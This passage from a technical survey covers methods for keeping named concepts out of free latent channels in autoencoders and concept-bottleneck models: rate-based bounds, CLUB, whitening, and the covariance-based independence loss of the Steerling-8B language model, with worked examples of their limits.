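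Training therefore has to use a bound, and only an upper bound is safe to minimise. If the upper bound is 0.1 bits, the leak is at most 0.1 bits. According to *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), the fundamental problem with adversaries is that they minimise a lower bound, which can be arbitrarily far below the true leak when the classifiers are limited, as they always are in practice. But an upper bound has to be fairly tight to be informative. A yes/no concept can't leak more than one bit, so an upper bound of 50 bits adds no information.

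### Charging for every bit in the free channel

In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) derived an upper bound that needs no adversary. It applies to an autoencoder whose decoder receives the true labels $c$ along with $u$. Here $e(u\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over free codes, and $d(x\mid u,c)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the original sample.

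The chain rule for mutual information splits what $u$ reveals about $x$ and $c$ together in two ways:

$$I(u;x) + I(u;c\mid x) = I(u;c) + I(u;x\mid c)$$

The encoder sees only $x$, so once $x$ is known, $u$ adds nothing about $c$, and $I(u;c\mid x)=0$. That leaves

$$I(u;c) = I(u;x) - I(u;x\mid c) = I(u;x) - H(x\mid c) + H(x\mid u,c)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the sample that remains when someone knows both channels. Nobody can compute it, but the decoder's average loss can't be lower than it, for the same reason that a probe's loss can't be lower than $H(c\mid u)$. Substituting the decoder's loss gives the bound:

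$$I(u;c) \;\le\; \underbrace{I(u;x)}_{\text{rate}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 d(x\mid u,c)\right]}_{\text{reconstruction loss}} - \underbrace{H(x\mid c)}_{\text{constant}}$$

The *rate* is the number of bits the free code carries about the sample. The constant depends only on the data, so it does not affect training.

A small example shows how this removes a copied concept. Suppose each picture consists of four independent bits, one for the smile and three for everything else, so $H(x\mid c)=3$. Assume also that the decoder is optimal for its input.

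| What $u$ stores | Rate | Loss with $c$ | Bound on the leak | Rate + loss without $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other three bits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All four bits | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

If the decoder doesn't receive $c$, all three codes have the same loss. If it does receive $c$, storing the smile again in $u$ adds one bit to the rate without improving reconstruction, so compression pushes the copy out. Unlike the penalty in the single-cell model of Andersson and colleagues, this one applies to $u$ alone, so a second copy increases it.

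Penalizing the rate also favors a relative code, which reconstruction alone doesn't. Suppose there are four equally common mouth shapes, two of them smiles. Storing the shape directly takes two bits and reveals the smile label. Storing only which of the two shapes it is, given the label, takes one bit and reveals nothing about the label. But the bound doesn't determine which smile shares a code with which non-smile, so the reference ambiguity of Szabó and colleagues remains, and an edit to the label could turn a slight smile into a deep frown.

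In the last row of the table, the sum of rate and loss is as low for an empty code as for a clean one. Designers often give reconstruction extra weight to avoid an empty code, but this weakens the penalty on leaked bits relative to the reconstruction term.

### What the weight does, and how loose the bound is

Moyer and colleagues add the bound, with weight $\lambda$, to the usual loss of a variational autoencoder. That loss already contains a rate term, which measures how far each code's distribution is from a fixed prior $p(u)$. Let $e(u)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and $R$ the reconstruction loss. Collecting terms and dividing by $1+\lambda$ leaves

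$$R + I(u;x) + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(e(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ therefore leaves the penalty on each stored bit unchanged relative to reconstruction, and only relaxes the requirement that the overall distribution of codes match the prior. An ordinary conditional autoencoder of this type, with $\lambda=0$, already applies the full penalty to a second copy of the concept.

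In practice $\lambda$ does add pressure, because Moyer and colleagues can't compute $I(u;x)$ exactly either. They replace it with the average divergence between the code distributions of pairs of samples, which has a closed form for Gaussians but overstates $I(u;x)$. For a dataset of two photographs whose codes are six standard deviations apart, the code can carry at most one bit about which photograph it came from, but the pairwise formula gives 13 bits.

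The decoder's poor fit loosens the bound further. A decoder that treats pixel errors as independent will assign real photographs far too low a probability, and the excess loss can easily exceed the one bit at stake. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* raises a related objection, that a conditional decoder nearly always needs either a complex model or a restrictive assumption of independent features. This complexity is less of an objection here, because a generator has to train a decoder anyway. The bound explains why training pushes toward less leakage, but $H(x\mid c)$ is unknown for photographs, so the training loss can't be used to calculate how much leakage remains.

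The argument also assumes that the decoder receives true labels. If it receives predictions that are wrong 5 percent of the time, a copy of the concept in the free channel can again improve reconstruction. For a balanced concept and a well-calibrated decoder, the copy reduces the reconstruction loss by at most 0.29 bits but adds a full bit to the penalty, so the total loss still rises. A decoder trained on squared error isn't calibrated in this sense. Drawing the wrong mouth may add much more than 0.29 bits to its loss, enough that the copy lowers the total.

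### Tests on personal records and handwritten digits

Moyer and colleagues tested the penalty on two tables of personal data. The first covered 1,000 people, and the task was to hide age group while predicting good credit. The second had 45,222 census records, and the task was to hide gender while predicting whether a person passed a $50,000 threshold. In addition to the decoder, these models had a third branch for the prediction task. The researchers then trained new classifiers to recover the hidden attribute from the 30 numbers of the free code.

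| | Age recovered | Credit predicted | Gender recovered | $50,000 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner value | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.752 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.882 | 0.842 |
| Adversarial training | 0.811 | 0.695 | 0.888 | 0.831 |
| Rate-based bound | 0.698 | 0.710 | 0.776 | 0.842 |

The Variational Fair Autoencoder, an older method, matches statistics of the code across the values of the attribute. The credit dataset is too small to distinguish the methods well. On the census data, the rate-based penalty hid gender much better than the other two methods without reducing task accuracy, and it remained better against classifiers with zero to three hidden layers. Some information about gender still leaked, since an accuracy of 0.776 implies a leak of at least 0.14 bits, compared with about 0.4 bits for each of the other methods.

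Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low recovery rates first reported for the adversarial method, and they suggest that they may have accidentally built a stronger test classifier. They found that the encoder and adversary got stuck at a point where the adversary couldn't predict the attribute but a new one could predict it easily. Elazar and Goldberg found much the same with tweets.

The evidence for generation is only visual, with no steerability score or measure of image quality. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, with the digit's identity as the concept, encoded one digit and decoded it as each of the others. Slant and stroke thickness carried over. Some styles failed to transfer between curved and straight digits, as one would expect if part of the style has no counterpart in the other digit.

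### Giving the known channel more room

Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, also minimise the mutual information between the free channel and the labels, but they change the known channel too. Their Conditional Subspace VAE gives each concept its own small latent space, which is two-dimensional in all the experiments. For glasses, faces with one label value cluster tightly around the origin of this space, and faces with the other spread out around (3, 3). The position within the spread can describe the style of the glasses. This removes one cause of leakage, because rims and tinted lenses no longer have to be encoded in $u$.

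To reduce the leak, Klys and colleagues maximise the entropy of a classifier trained alongside the model, which they acknowledge can be seen as an adversarial component. Roy and Boddeti proposed the same kind of entropy loss, so the model has no certified upper bound on leakage, even though its derivation uses mutual information. A classifier that had learned nothing would also produce predictions with maximum entropy.

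To test editing, Klys and colleagues changed a face's label and used a separate classifier to check whether the output showed the requested value. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| | Facial expression | Glasses | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without labels | 19.1 | 25.0 | 49.8 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 63.0 | 96.0 | 88.9 |
| Conditional, with adversary | 62.3 | 95.2 | 88.0 |
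| Conditional Subspace VAE | 76.2 | 99.6 | 97.8 |

Adding an adversary to the conditional autoencoder didn't help. That fits the rate argument, since a conditional autoencoder already penalizes copying the label into the free code, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The gain in the last row probably comes from the larger known channel, because the last two models both train a classifier against the free code. The paper doesn't test the Conditional Subspace VAE without the information term, so that term's contribution is unknown. It also doesn't report results for a new classifier trained on the finished free code.

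That model compresses the free channel only lightly. Its loss gives reconstruction a weight of 20 and the free channel's divergence from its prior a weight of 0.2, so it penalizes a bit stored in $u$ one hundredth as much as a bit of reconstruction error. Most of the suppression therefore has to come from the entropy term, which has a weight of 10.

A second test compared edited faces with real photographs of the same person wearing the requested expression, so it covered the rest of the picture as well as the concept. The mean squared error was 91.2 before any edit, 74.3 for the conditional autoencoder and 71.1 for the Conditional Subspace VAE. These improvements are smaller than they appear, because the autoencoder without labels also reduced the error to 75.9, even though its edits produced the right expression only 19 percent of the time. Much of the reduction may come from blurring,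 which tends to lower squared error. Klys and colleagues also chose each model's settings to minimise this error on validation data, and their own model had two numbers per concept to adjust, while the conditional ones had one.

The information term does not stop the larger known channel from carrying pose or lighting. Almudévar and colleagues address this reverse leak in classifiers with a variational bottleneck on each named concept.

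### Comparing matched and shuffled pairs

The rate-based bound compresses everything in $u$ in order to squeeze out the concept. An alternative is to estimate $I(u;c)$ from samples and penalise only that. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound, train a network $q(c\mid u)$ to predict the concept from the free code. They then compare its log-probabilities on two kinds of pair:

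$$\hat I = \mathbb E_{\text{matched}}\left[\log_2 q(c\mid u)\right] - \mathbb E_{\text{shuffled}}\left[\log_2 q(c\mid u)\right]$$

In a matched pair, the code and the label come from the same photograph, while a shuffled pair takes its label from another photograph picked at random. If $u$ carries no information about $c$, shuffling makes no difference, and the estimate is zero whatever the network has learned.

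If $q$ equals the true conditional probability $p(c\mid u)$, then $\hat I$ is never below the mutual information. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\hat I - I(u;c) = \mathbb E_{c}\Big[\log_2 p(c) - \mathbb E_{u}\left[\log_2 p(c\mid u)\right]\Big]$$

The difference can't be negative, because $p(c)$ is the average of $p(c\mid u)$ over $u$, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. With a learned $q$, the estimate is an upper bound only if the joint distribution implied by $q$ is at least as close, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the true joint distribution of codes and labels as to the product of their marginals.

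If $u$ predicts a balanced concept with 99 percent reliability, the true leak is 0.92 bits.

| Network $q$ | Estimated leak (bits) |
|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 3.25 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.00 |
| Correct probabilities with the labels swapped | −3.25 |

The first estimate is a valid but loose upper bound. An untrained network does not detect the leak at all. The last case occurs when the encoder reverses its code faster than the network can relearn it. The encoder then gets its largest reward even though the channel still contains nearly all the information about the concept.

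Cheng and colleagues prove that if the network's error is at most $\varepsilon$, the estimate is either an upper bound or less than $\varepsilon$ from the true value. But $\varepsilon$ is as hard to measure as the leak. The method resembles adversarial training, although the estimate is called an upper bound. It alternates between updating $q$ on a batch and updating the encoder. When $q$ is a classifier, the matched term is exactly the gradient-reversal loss, and the shuffled term is the only addition.

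The network can instead be a density $q(u\mid c)$ that predicts the free code from the concept. A common form is a Gaussian with a separate mean and spread for each entry, which can miss a different kind of leak. In the exclusive-or code, the concept is present when exactly one of two bits is 1. Each bit has the same mean and spread whether or not the concept is present, so the best Gaussian of this form is the same in both cases. Matched and shuffled pairs therefore score equally, and the estimate is zero even though the code leaks one full bit that a small neural classifier would find.

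On simulated 20-dimensional data with a known mutual information, CLUB had the lowest overall error of the estimators that Cheng and colleagues compared. Their other tests show that being an upper bound isn't enough for a usable penalty, which also needs stable gradients. They trained digit classifiers to ignore which of two datasets an image came from, by separating a content code from a dataset code. In one of these tests, CLUB reached 94 percent accuracy on the new dataset, and three lower bounds reached 83 to 88 percent. Two older upper bounds reached only about 76 percent, and one of them was so unstable on the hardest pair of datasets that its training loss never fell.

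In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which compressed images before classification, the learned $q$ gave slightly fewer errors than the exact conditional probabilities (1.10 against 1.12 percent). They attribute this to helpful noise. The difference is tiny, but it illustrates that better task accuracy doesn't demonstrate a better estimate of the leak.

### Whitening, correlation and mutual information compared

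Zabounidis and colleagues compared a CLUB penalty with two linear methods in their classifiers. During training, the final layers received true concepts, and gradients flowed back only through the free channel, so nothing pushed the models to compensate for wrong concept predictions. The free channels had 1 to 64 entries.

Whitening changes the architecture instead of the loss. It joins the concept and free channels into one vector, subtracts the batch average, rotates the vector so that its entries are uncorrelated, divides each entry by its standard deviation and rotates back. The covariance between any concept and any entry of the free channel is then zero. Zabounidis and colleagues use an iterative version, which can stop early to make training steadier but leaves some correlation.

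The cross-correlation method instead penalises the squared entries of the matrix that relates concepts to free entries. As printed, the formula skips the diagonal, which makes sense when decorrelating a vector's entries from each other. Here, though, the diagonal relates the first concept to the first free entry, the second to the second and so on, so skipping it would let those pairs stay correlated without penalty. If the code does the same, the method was weakened by a flaw unrelated to its principle.

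In the earlier results on bird species, whitening and the mutual-information loss had similar accuracy under correct interventions, but their accuracy differed widely when the concepts came from another bird. The following results compare their accuracy on the everyday objects of CIFAR-100, with its 20 groups of classes as concepts, and on knee X-rays.

| Free channel | Objects: predicted groups | True groups | Another image's | Knees: predicted concepts | True concepts | Another image's |
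|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| No suppression | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Cross-correlation | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Mutual information | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

On the objects, the linear methods had almost no effect. When another image's group is filled in, a model that relied fully on the known channel could be right at most about 5 percent of the time, when the two images happen to share a group. The mutual-information model comes close, at 8 percent. The other models' accuracy barely changes.

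A simple geometry would explain this. Suppose there are two groups of two classes each, and the free vector is $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ for the classes in the first group and $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ for those in the second. The vectors in each group average to zero, so the group has no covariance with either entry. A single linear layer with one score per class, like the object classifier's final layer, can still pick the right class, and the class determines the group. The same geometry weakens the case for linear adversaries in language models with a linear output layer, such as that of Sun and colleagues, because a layer with a score for every token can use an encoding of the concept that no linear classifier of the concept can detect.

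Whitening did better on the knee data, where it scored within four points of the mutual-information loss on true concepts. The knee concepts are ordered grades of severity, so a linear relationship is more plausible.

Whitening also did best on a version of the bird data that kept the annotators' noisy labels for each picture. With the recorded concepts filled in, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the unsuppressed model and 0.75 for the mutual-information model. Only the mutual-information model relied on the concepts to any degree, which was a disadvantage because the labels were noisy. Its score fell to 0.54 when the concepts came from another bird, while the others stayed above 0.7. The mutual-information loss also reduced accuracy without any intervention, by 3 points on both bird datasets and 5 on the knees, but not on the objects.

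All of these results come from classifiers. The geometric weakness of linear penalties also applies to generators, since it concerns the code and not the task. But the size of the benefit doesn't carry over, because these classifiers needed at most 64 free entries, whereas a generator needs a much larger $u$, where a density $q(u\mid c)$ is harder to fit and a leaked detail is more useful. The accuracies also can't be translated into image quality.

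### Recent generators with an information penalty

Published examples since 2025 are few. The closest is *VQ-Style* (2026), a generator of human motion that separates the content of a movement, such as walking, from its style. Style has labels and content does not, so the content codes act as the free channel. Each code is an entry from a finite list, called a codebook, which makes the information estimate a matter of counting:

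$$I = \sum_{z,\,l} p(z,l)\log\frac{p(z,l)}{p(z)\,p(l)}$$

Here $z$ is a content code, $l$ is a style label, and the probabilities are averages over sampled motions. Training does not require updating an auxiliary network as the encoder changes. To change the style, the model combines the content codes of one clip with the style codes of another.

With 512 codes, 10 styles and 10,000 independent samples, chance alone would add about 0.3 bits to an estimate made by counting. The formula also considers one code at a time, so it can't detect a style that only a combination of codes reveals.

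*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another finite-sample estimator, which smooths the samples with Gaussian kernels, to penalise leakage into single predicted concepts. The model is a classifier, and Cheng and colleagues note that kernel estimates become unreliable as the number of dimensions grows, so the method would be hard to apply to a free channel with hundreds of entries.

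*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* keeps the conditional decoder of Moyer and colleagues but replaces compression with a direct penalty on dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The autoencoder works on a language model's internal vectors instead of on text. The criterion measures covariance after mapping $u$ and $c$ into a richer set of features, and with suitable features it is zero only if the two are independent. By the identity behind the rate-based bound, if reconstruction from $u$ and $c$ is perfect and $I(u;c)=0$, then $I(u;x)=H(x\mid c)$, so the free code keeps everything about the sample except the concept. The paper states that this describes the ideal solution, which training on finite data may not reach.

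Other recent generators have no such penalty. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (Balaji, Kumar and Varshney, 2026) builds a bottleneck for small molecules in which each concept is the presence of a particular substructure. With 35 largely uncorrelated concepts, switching one on worked 13.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent for a conditional model. Balaji and colleagues suspect leakage within the bottleneck but don't measure it. Some of the failures occur because many single changes require a combination of concepts that is absent from the training data, which an information penalty on $u$ wouldn't fix. When they instead moved to the nearest combination found in the training data, success rose to 25.1 percent, compared with 18.9 percent for the conditional model.

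*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) goes further and questions whether independence is the right goal. Its classifiers model the concepts and the free channel as jointly Gaussian, so intervening on a concept shifts the free entries by an amount that depends on their covariance with it. Full independence would prevent this shift, so the paper aims for a free channel that depends on the concepts without duplicating them. The equivalent in a face generator would be adding eye make-up when the user asks for lipstick. The face would be more typical, but a user who wanted only the lipstick would consider the edit a failure.

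## A covariance penalty in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model

Mutual information gets harder to estimate as the free channel grows, and Steerling-8B has a free channel of 4,096 numbers per token alongside more than 33,000 named concepts. Its developer, Guide Labs, chose a much simpler penalty, the squared covariance between the two channels, which needs only a few matrix operations per batch and no adversary or estimator. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues reported how this penalty behaved in models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. All measurements of the penalty come from Guide Labs.

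### Three parts that add up to the hidden state

Steerling is a diffusion language model. During training, a mask hides some of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the rest. To generate text, the model starts from a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over several steps.

For each position, the network computes a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes $h$ to a linear layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Steerling first splits $h$ into three parts:

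$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

- The known part $\hat k$ is the known channel. A small network predicts a probability $k_i$ for each of 33,732 named concepts. Each concept has a learned vector $K_i$ with 4,096 entries, and $\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i$.
- The unknown part $\hat u$ has the same form, but with 101,196 "unknown concepts" that have no labels and that the model learns for itself.
- The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other two parts fail to reproduce.

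The free channel therefore consists of $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ together. If $W_y$ is the final layer's weight vector for token $y$, that token's logit is

$$\ell_y = W_y\cdot\hat k + W_y\cdot\hat u + W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

Steerling adds its three channels together, whereas the image generators of Ismail and colleagues concatenate theirs. Steerling's final layer therefore applies the same weights to all three. Suppose $\hat k$ contributes 3 to the logit of "plaintiff" because the text is legal, and $\hat u$ contributes 5 for the same reason. A user who sets "legal text" to zero removes only the 3, so $\hat u$ still adds 5 to the logit.

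### Labels for a trillion tokens

Because 1.2 trillion tokens are too many to label by hand, Guide Labs had a language model write free-form tags for a sample of documents, clustered nearly 14 million distinct tags into the 33,732 concepts, and trained a smaller model to annotate the remaining documents. Each label applies to a whole chunk of roughly 150 to 256 tokens.

The concept loss therefore combines the predictions for a chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

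$$k_i^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1-k_{i,t})$$

It then compares this probability with the chunk's label by cross-entropy.

The labels are noisy, and labeling errors encourage leakage. Another language model rated how well the annotator's concepts fit held-out chunks, and the average rating was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

It is also hard to tell how accurate the known channel is, because Steerling's published concept loss of 0.002 is too coarse to show how much better than guessing the predictions are. The loss is averaged over all the concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In the held-out test, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same average probability would have a loss of about 0.0023 nats, which also rounds to 0.002.

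### What the unknown part learns to copy

The unknown part $\hat u$ has no labels, so training gives it a target. Let $c_i$ be 1 if concept $i$ has a label in the chunk and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the labelled concepts from the hidden state leaves

$$\hat u^{\text{target}} = h - \sum_i c_i K_i$$

and the reconstruction loss is the squared distance between $\hat u$ and this target, averaged over masked positions.

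This target can let named concepts into $\hat u$ in two ways. First, if the annotator fails to label a legal chunk, the sum omits the vector for "legal text", and $\hat u$ is trained to reproduce all the legal content in the hidden state. Second, even when the label is correct, the subtraction removes a fixed amount, which may leave some legal content behind. If the hidden state at "plaintiff" contains 8 units of legal content and the concept's vector accounts for 3, the other 5 stay in the target. The label presumably applies equally to every token in the chunk, so it can't account for the difference between "plaintiff" and "the".

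### The independence loss

To keep the concepts out, Madsen and colleagues add a penalty that they adapted from the single-cell generator of Andersson and colleagues. Take the $M$ masked positions in a batch. Stack their $\hat u$ vectors into one matrix and their $\hat k$ vectors into another, then subtract each column's average. Call the results $\Psi$ and $\Phi$. With $d = 4{,}096$, the loss is

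$$\mathcal L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(M-1)}\,\big\|\Psi^\top\Phi\big\|_F^2$$

Each entry of $\Psi^\top\Phi$ measures how one number in $\hat u$ varies with one number in $\hat k$ across the batch. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all 16.8 million entries. The loss is zero only when every number in $\hat u$ has zero covariance with every number in $\hat k$.

Apart from the scaling, this is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion with a linear kernel, which does not map the variables into richer features. It is therefore zero for any uncorrelated pair, even if the two are dependent.

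In the full training objective, the language-modelling, concept, reconstruction and independence losses each have a weight of one. The independence loss treats $\hat k$ as fixed, so its gradient can't reduce the covariance by damaging the known concepts. According to the description of the objective, the gradients of the reconstruction and independence losses update only the network that produces $\hat u$.

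The two losses can conflict, because reconstruction asks $\hat u$ to copy a target that may itself vary with $\hat k$. Suppose the target contains a full copy of one entry of $\hat k$, with variance 1, and $\hat u$ reproduces a fraction $a$ of it. As printed, the two losses add up to

$$(1-a)^2 + \frac{M-1}{d^2}\,a^2, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad a = \frac{1}{1+(M-1)/d^2}$$

Steerling trained on about 5.2 million tokens per step. With half of them masked, $a$ is 0.86, so $\hat u$ keeps most of the copy. If each of the 320 processors computed the loss on its own share of the batch, $a$ would be above 0.999. If the code also averages the reconstruction error over the 4,096 entries, which the printed formula doesn't do, $a$ would be 0.33 per processor and close to zero for the full batch. A larger variance in $\hat k$ would also strengthen the penalty. In this toy calculation, a weight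 of one could have any effect from almost no suppression to nearly complete suppression. Madsen and colleagues report no run without the independence loss.

### True labels in place of predictions

During part of training, the decoder receives $\sum_i c_i K_i$, built from the labels, instead of the predicted $\hat k$. One reason is that early concept predictions are close to noise. The other is that if the decoder always received predictions, the language-modelling loss could push them to carry useful information unrelated to the named concepts, which would be leakage in the reverse direction.

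The probability of using true labels starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining. In a test with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, letting the probability fall to zero left language performance unchanged but reduced the concepts' alignment score from about 3.7 to 2.6. This score measures, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes match the concept's name. Mid-training, a later stage, lowers the probability to zero anyway, because the model has no true labels when it is in use.

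Training also replaces the unknown part's prediction with its target, $h-\sum_i c_iK_i$, on a similar schedule. When training replaces both parts, their sum is exactly $h$. The decoder then receives the ordinary hidden state, so the language-modelling loss doesn't push it to rely on one channel over the other.

### What zero covariance rules out

If $\hat u$ and $\hat k$ have zero covariance, no linear formula can predict $\hat k$ from $\hat u$ better than the average of $\hat k$ does, a property called *linear guardedness*. The least-squares coefficients are the covariance of $\hat u$ with $\hat k$ multiplied by the (pseudo-)inverse covariance of $\hat u$, so they are all zero. *MidSteer* (2026) restates the theorem that, for linear predictors and squared error, guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance.

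A closed-form method called *LEACE* (2023) achieves it in an already trained representation, without a training penalty. For a representation $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the edited version is

$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(x-\mu)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales $x$ so that its entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The projection $P$ picks out the directions that still vary with the concept, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ returns them to the original scale so that they can be subtracted. Among linear edits that remove all the covariance, this one changes $x$ least in expected squared distance. For a yes/no concept, it removes at most one direction.

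Steerling has far too many concepts for this to work directly. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) applies the same method to a target that is a vector. If the matrix of covariances between the representation and the target is invertible, the only linear map that removes all the covariances is the zero map, however small the covariances are. LEACE could therefore erase the whole unknown part if it were applied to $\hat u$ with $\hat k$ as the target. The network that produces $\hat u$ can avoid this during training because it isn't limited to a linear map.

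A variant, Oracle LEACE, is closer to Steerling's design. It uses the concept values $z$ and subtracts only what they predict about $x$:

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z-\mathbb E[z])$$

Steerling's reconstruction target also subtracts a weighted sum of labels from the hidden state, but it uses the learned vectors $K_i$ instead of the regression coefficients $\Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$. If the vectors equalled the corresponding coefficients, the target would have no covariance with any labelled concept, and reconstruction would no longer conflict with the penalty. Neither loss trains $K_i$ to match those coefficients.

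### What zero covariance allows

Linear guardedness is much weaker than independence, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests linearly erased representations with non-linear classifiers. Steerling's published equations imply at least four ways a named concept could remain in the free channel at zero loss. Madsen and colleagues report no probes that would show whether any of them occurs.

The first is a non-linear copy. Let $k$ have a standard normal distribution, and let the free channel store $u=k^2-1$. The mean of $u$ is zero, and

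$$\operatorname{Cov}(u,k) = \mathbb E[k^3]-\mathbb E[k] = 0$$

Yet $u$ gives the size of $k$ exactly, but not its sign. If $u=3$, then $k$ is either 2 or −2. A normal distribution is a simplification, since Steerling's concept probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but yes/no concepts allow the same kind of leak. If $u$ is 1 or −1 at random when the concept is absent and 3 or −3 at random when it is present, the covariance is zero, yet the size of $u$ shows whether the concept is present.

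Another kind of leak is linear and arises because Steerling has more concepts than dimensions. The penalty compares $\hat u$ with the sum $\hat k$, not with the separate probabilities $k_i$. Suppose three independent concepts with variance 1 share a two-dimensional space, with vectors $K_1=(1,0)$, $K_2=(0,1)$ and $K_3=(1,1)$. Then

$$\hat k = (k_1+k_3,\;k_2+k_3)$$

If the free channel stores $u=k_1+k_2-k_3$, its covariance with each entry of $\hat k$ is $1-1=0$. But its covariance with each of the three concepts is 1 or −1, so a linear probe explains a third of the variance in any of them. With 33,732 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the covariances between one entry of $\hat u$ and the concepts can vary in at least 29,636 independent directions without affecting the loss. Penalising covariance with the $k_i$ directly would make the loss depend on all these covariances, but would require a matrix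 about eight times larger.

The third route is through wrong predictions. The penalty uses the model's predictions, not the labels, so it doesn't directly detect legal content in $\hat u$ when the known channel fails to predict that the text is legal. If $\hat u$ supplied the concept only where the known channel missed it, the two would be negatively correlated. The penalty would then push $\hat u$ to carry some of the concept elsewhere too, to bring the covariance back to zero.

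Finally, the penalty used in pretraining covers $\hat u$ but not $\varepsilon$. Because the three parts add up to $h$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat u,\hat k)+\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon,\hat k) = \operatorname{Cov}(h,\hat k)-\operatorname{Cov}(\hat k,\hat k)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $\hat u$, so if training changes only $\hat u$, any covariance that disappears from the first term reappears in the second, and the final layer still receives it. Dropout of $\varepsilon$, at a rate of 10 percent in pretraining, discourages the model from relying on this route but doesn't block it.

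Non-linear remnants mattered in the bowel-tissue experiment of Traeuble and colleagues, but the decoder in that experiment had non-linear layers. Those layers could use remnants that Steerling's linear final layer might not.

### The case for a linear penalty

Madsen and colleagues chose the linear kernel deliberately. Steerling adds its channels and passes the sum to a linear layer, and they call linear independence "the exact property concept attribution requires". Attribution here means dividing a logit among the parts of the hidden state that produced it. Across many tokens, the variance of the combined contribution of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ to a logit is

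$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat k^\top W_y)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat u^\top W_y)+2\,W_y^\top\operatorname{Cov}(\hat k,\hat u)\,W_y$$

When the covariance is zero, the last term vanishes, and the unknown part doesn't systematically raise the same logits as the known part. If it did, a concept's listed contribution would look smaller or larger than its real role.

This is a good argument for attribution. A single logit can be divided exactly at any covariance, because it is only a sum, but the penalty makes the shares easier to interpret. The argument doesn't show that a user can edit the concept, because the geometry that made whitening fail in the object classifiers of Zabounidis and colleagues also applies to a linear language-model head.

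Take four equally common next words, two about sport and two about politics, and give the hidden state three dimensions.

| Next word | Final-layer weights | $\hat u$ | $\hat k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| football | (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| tennis | (−1, 0, 0) | (−5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| senate | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| tariff | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −5, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

Within each topic, $\hat u$ averages to zero, so its covariance with $\hat k$ is zero. When the next word is "football", its logit is 5 and its probability is 99 percent. If a user then switches the topic to politics, $\hat k$ changes to (0, 0, 2) and the logits of "senate" and "tariff" rise from 0 to 2, but "football" still has a probability of 91 percent.

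In this example, the attribution correctly assigns all 5 points to the unknown part, but the edit still fails. Madsen and colleagues' argument therefore supports their penalty as a safeguard when explaining an output, but not as a sufficient one when controlling it.

### What the reported number measures

Steerling's independence loss is about 1.55 after mid-training. This number has no natural unit, and several things can change it without changing how much $\hat u$ reveals about the concepts.

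The loss is the average squared covariance multiplied by $M-1$. A value of 1.55 corresponds to a typical covariance of about 0.012 if $M$ is 10,000 and about 0.0012 if $M$ is a million. Doubling the number of masked tokens doubles the contribution of any real covariance. The usual form of the criterion avoids this problem by dividing by $(M-1)^2$.

The penalty also depends on the scale of $\hat u$. Doubling every number in it quadruples the loss, although a probe would find the same information. Madsen and colleagues call the penalty normalised, but the formula divides only by the number of dimensions and tokens, not by the variances. A correlation, which does divide by them, would be easier to compare across models.

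The loss also stays above zero when the channels are independent, because a finite batch always contains some chance covariance. If the tokens are independent draws, the expected loss from chance alone is the average variance of the entries in $\hat u$ times that of the entries in $\hat k$. If those variances were 1, this chance level would be 1 and most of Steerling's 1.55 could be noise, but if they were much smaller, nearly all of it would be real dependence. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, which raises the chance level further. Madsen and colleagues don't publish the variances or the loss for shuffled pairs, which would estimate the chance level directly.

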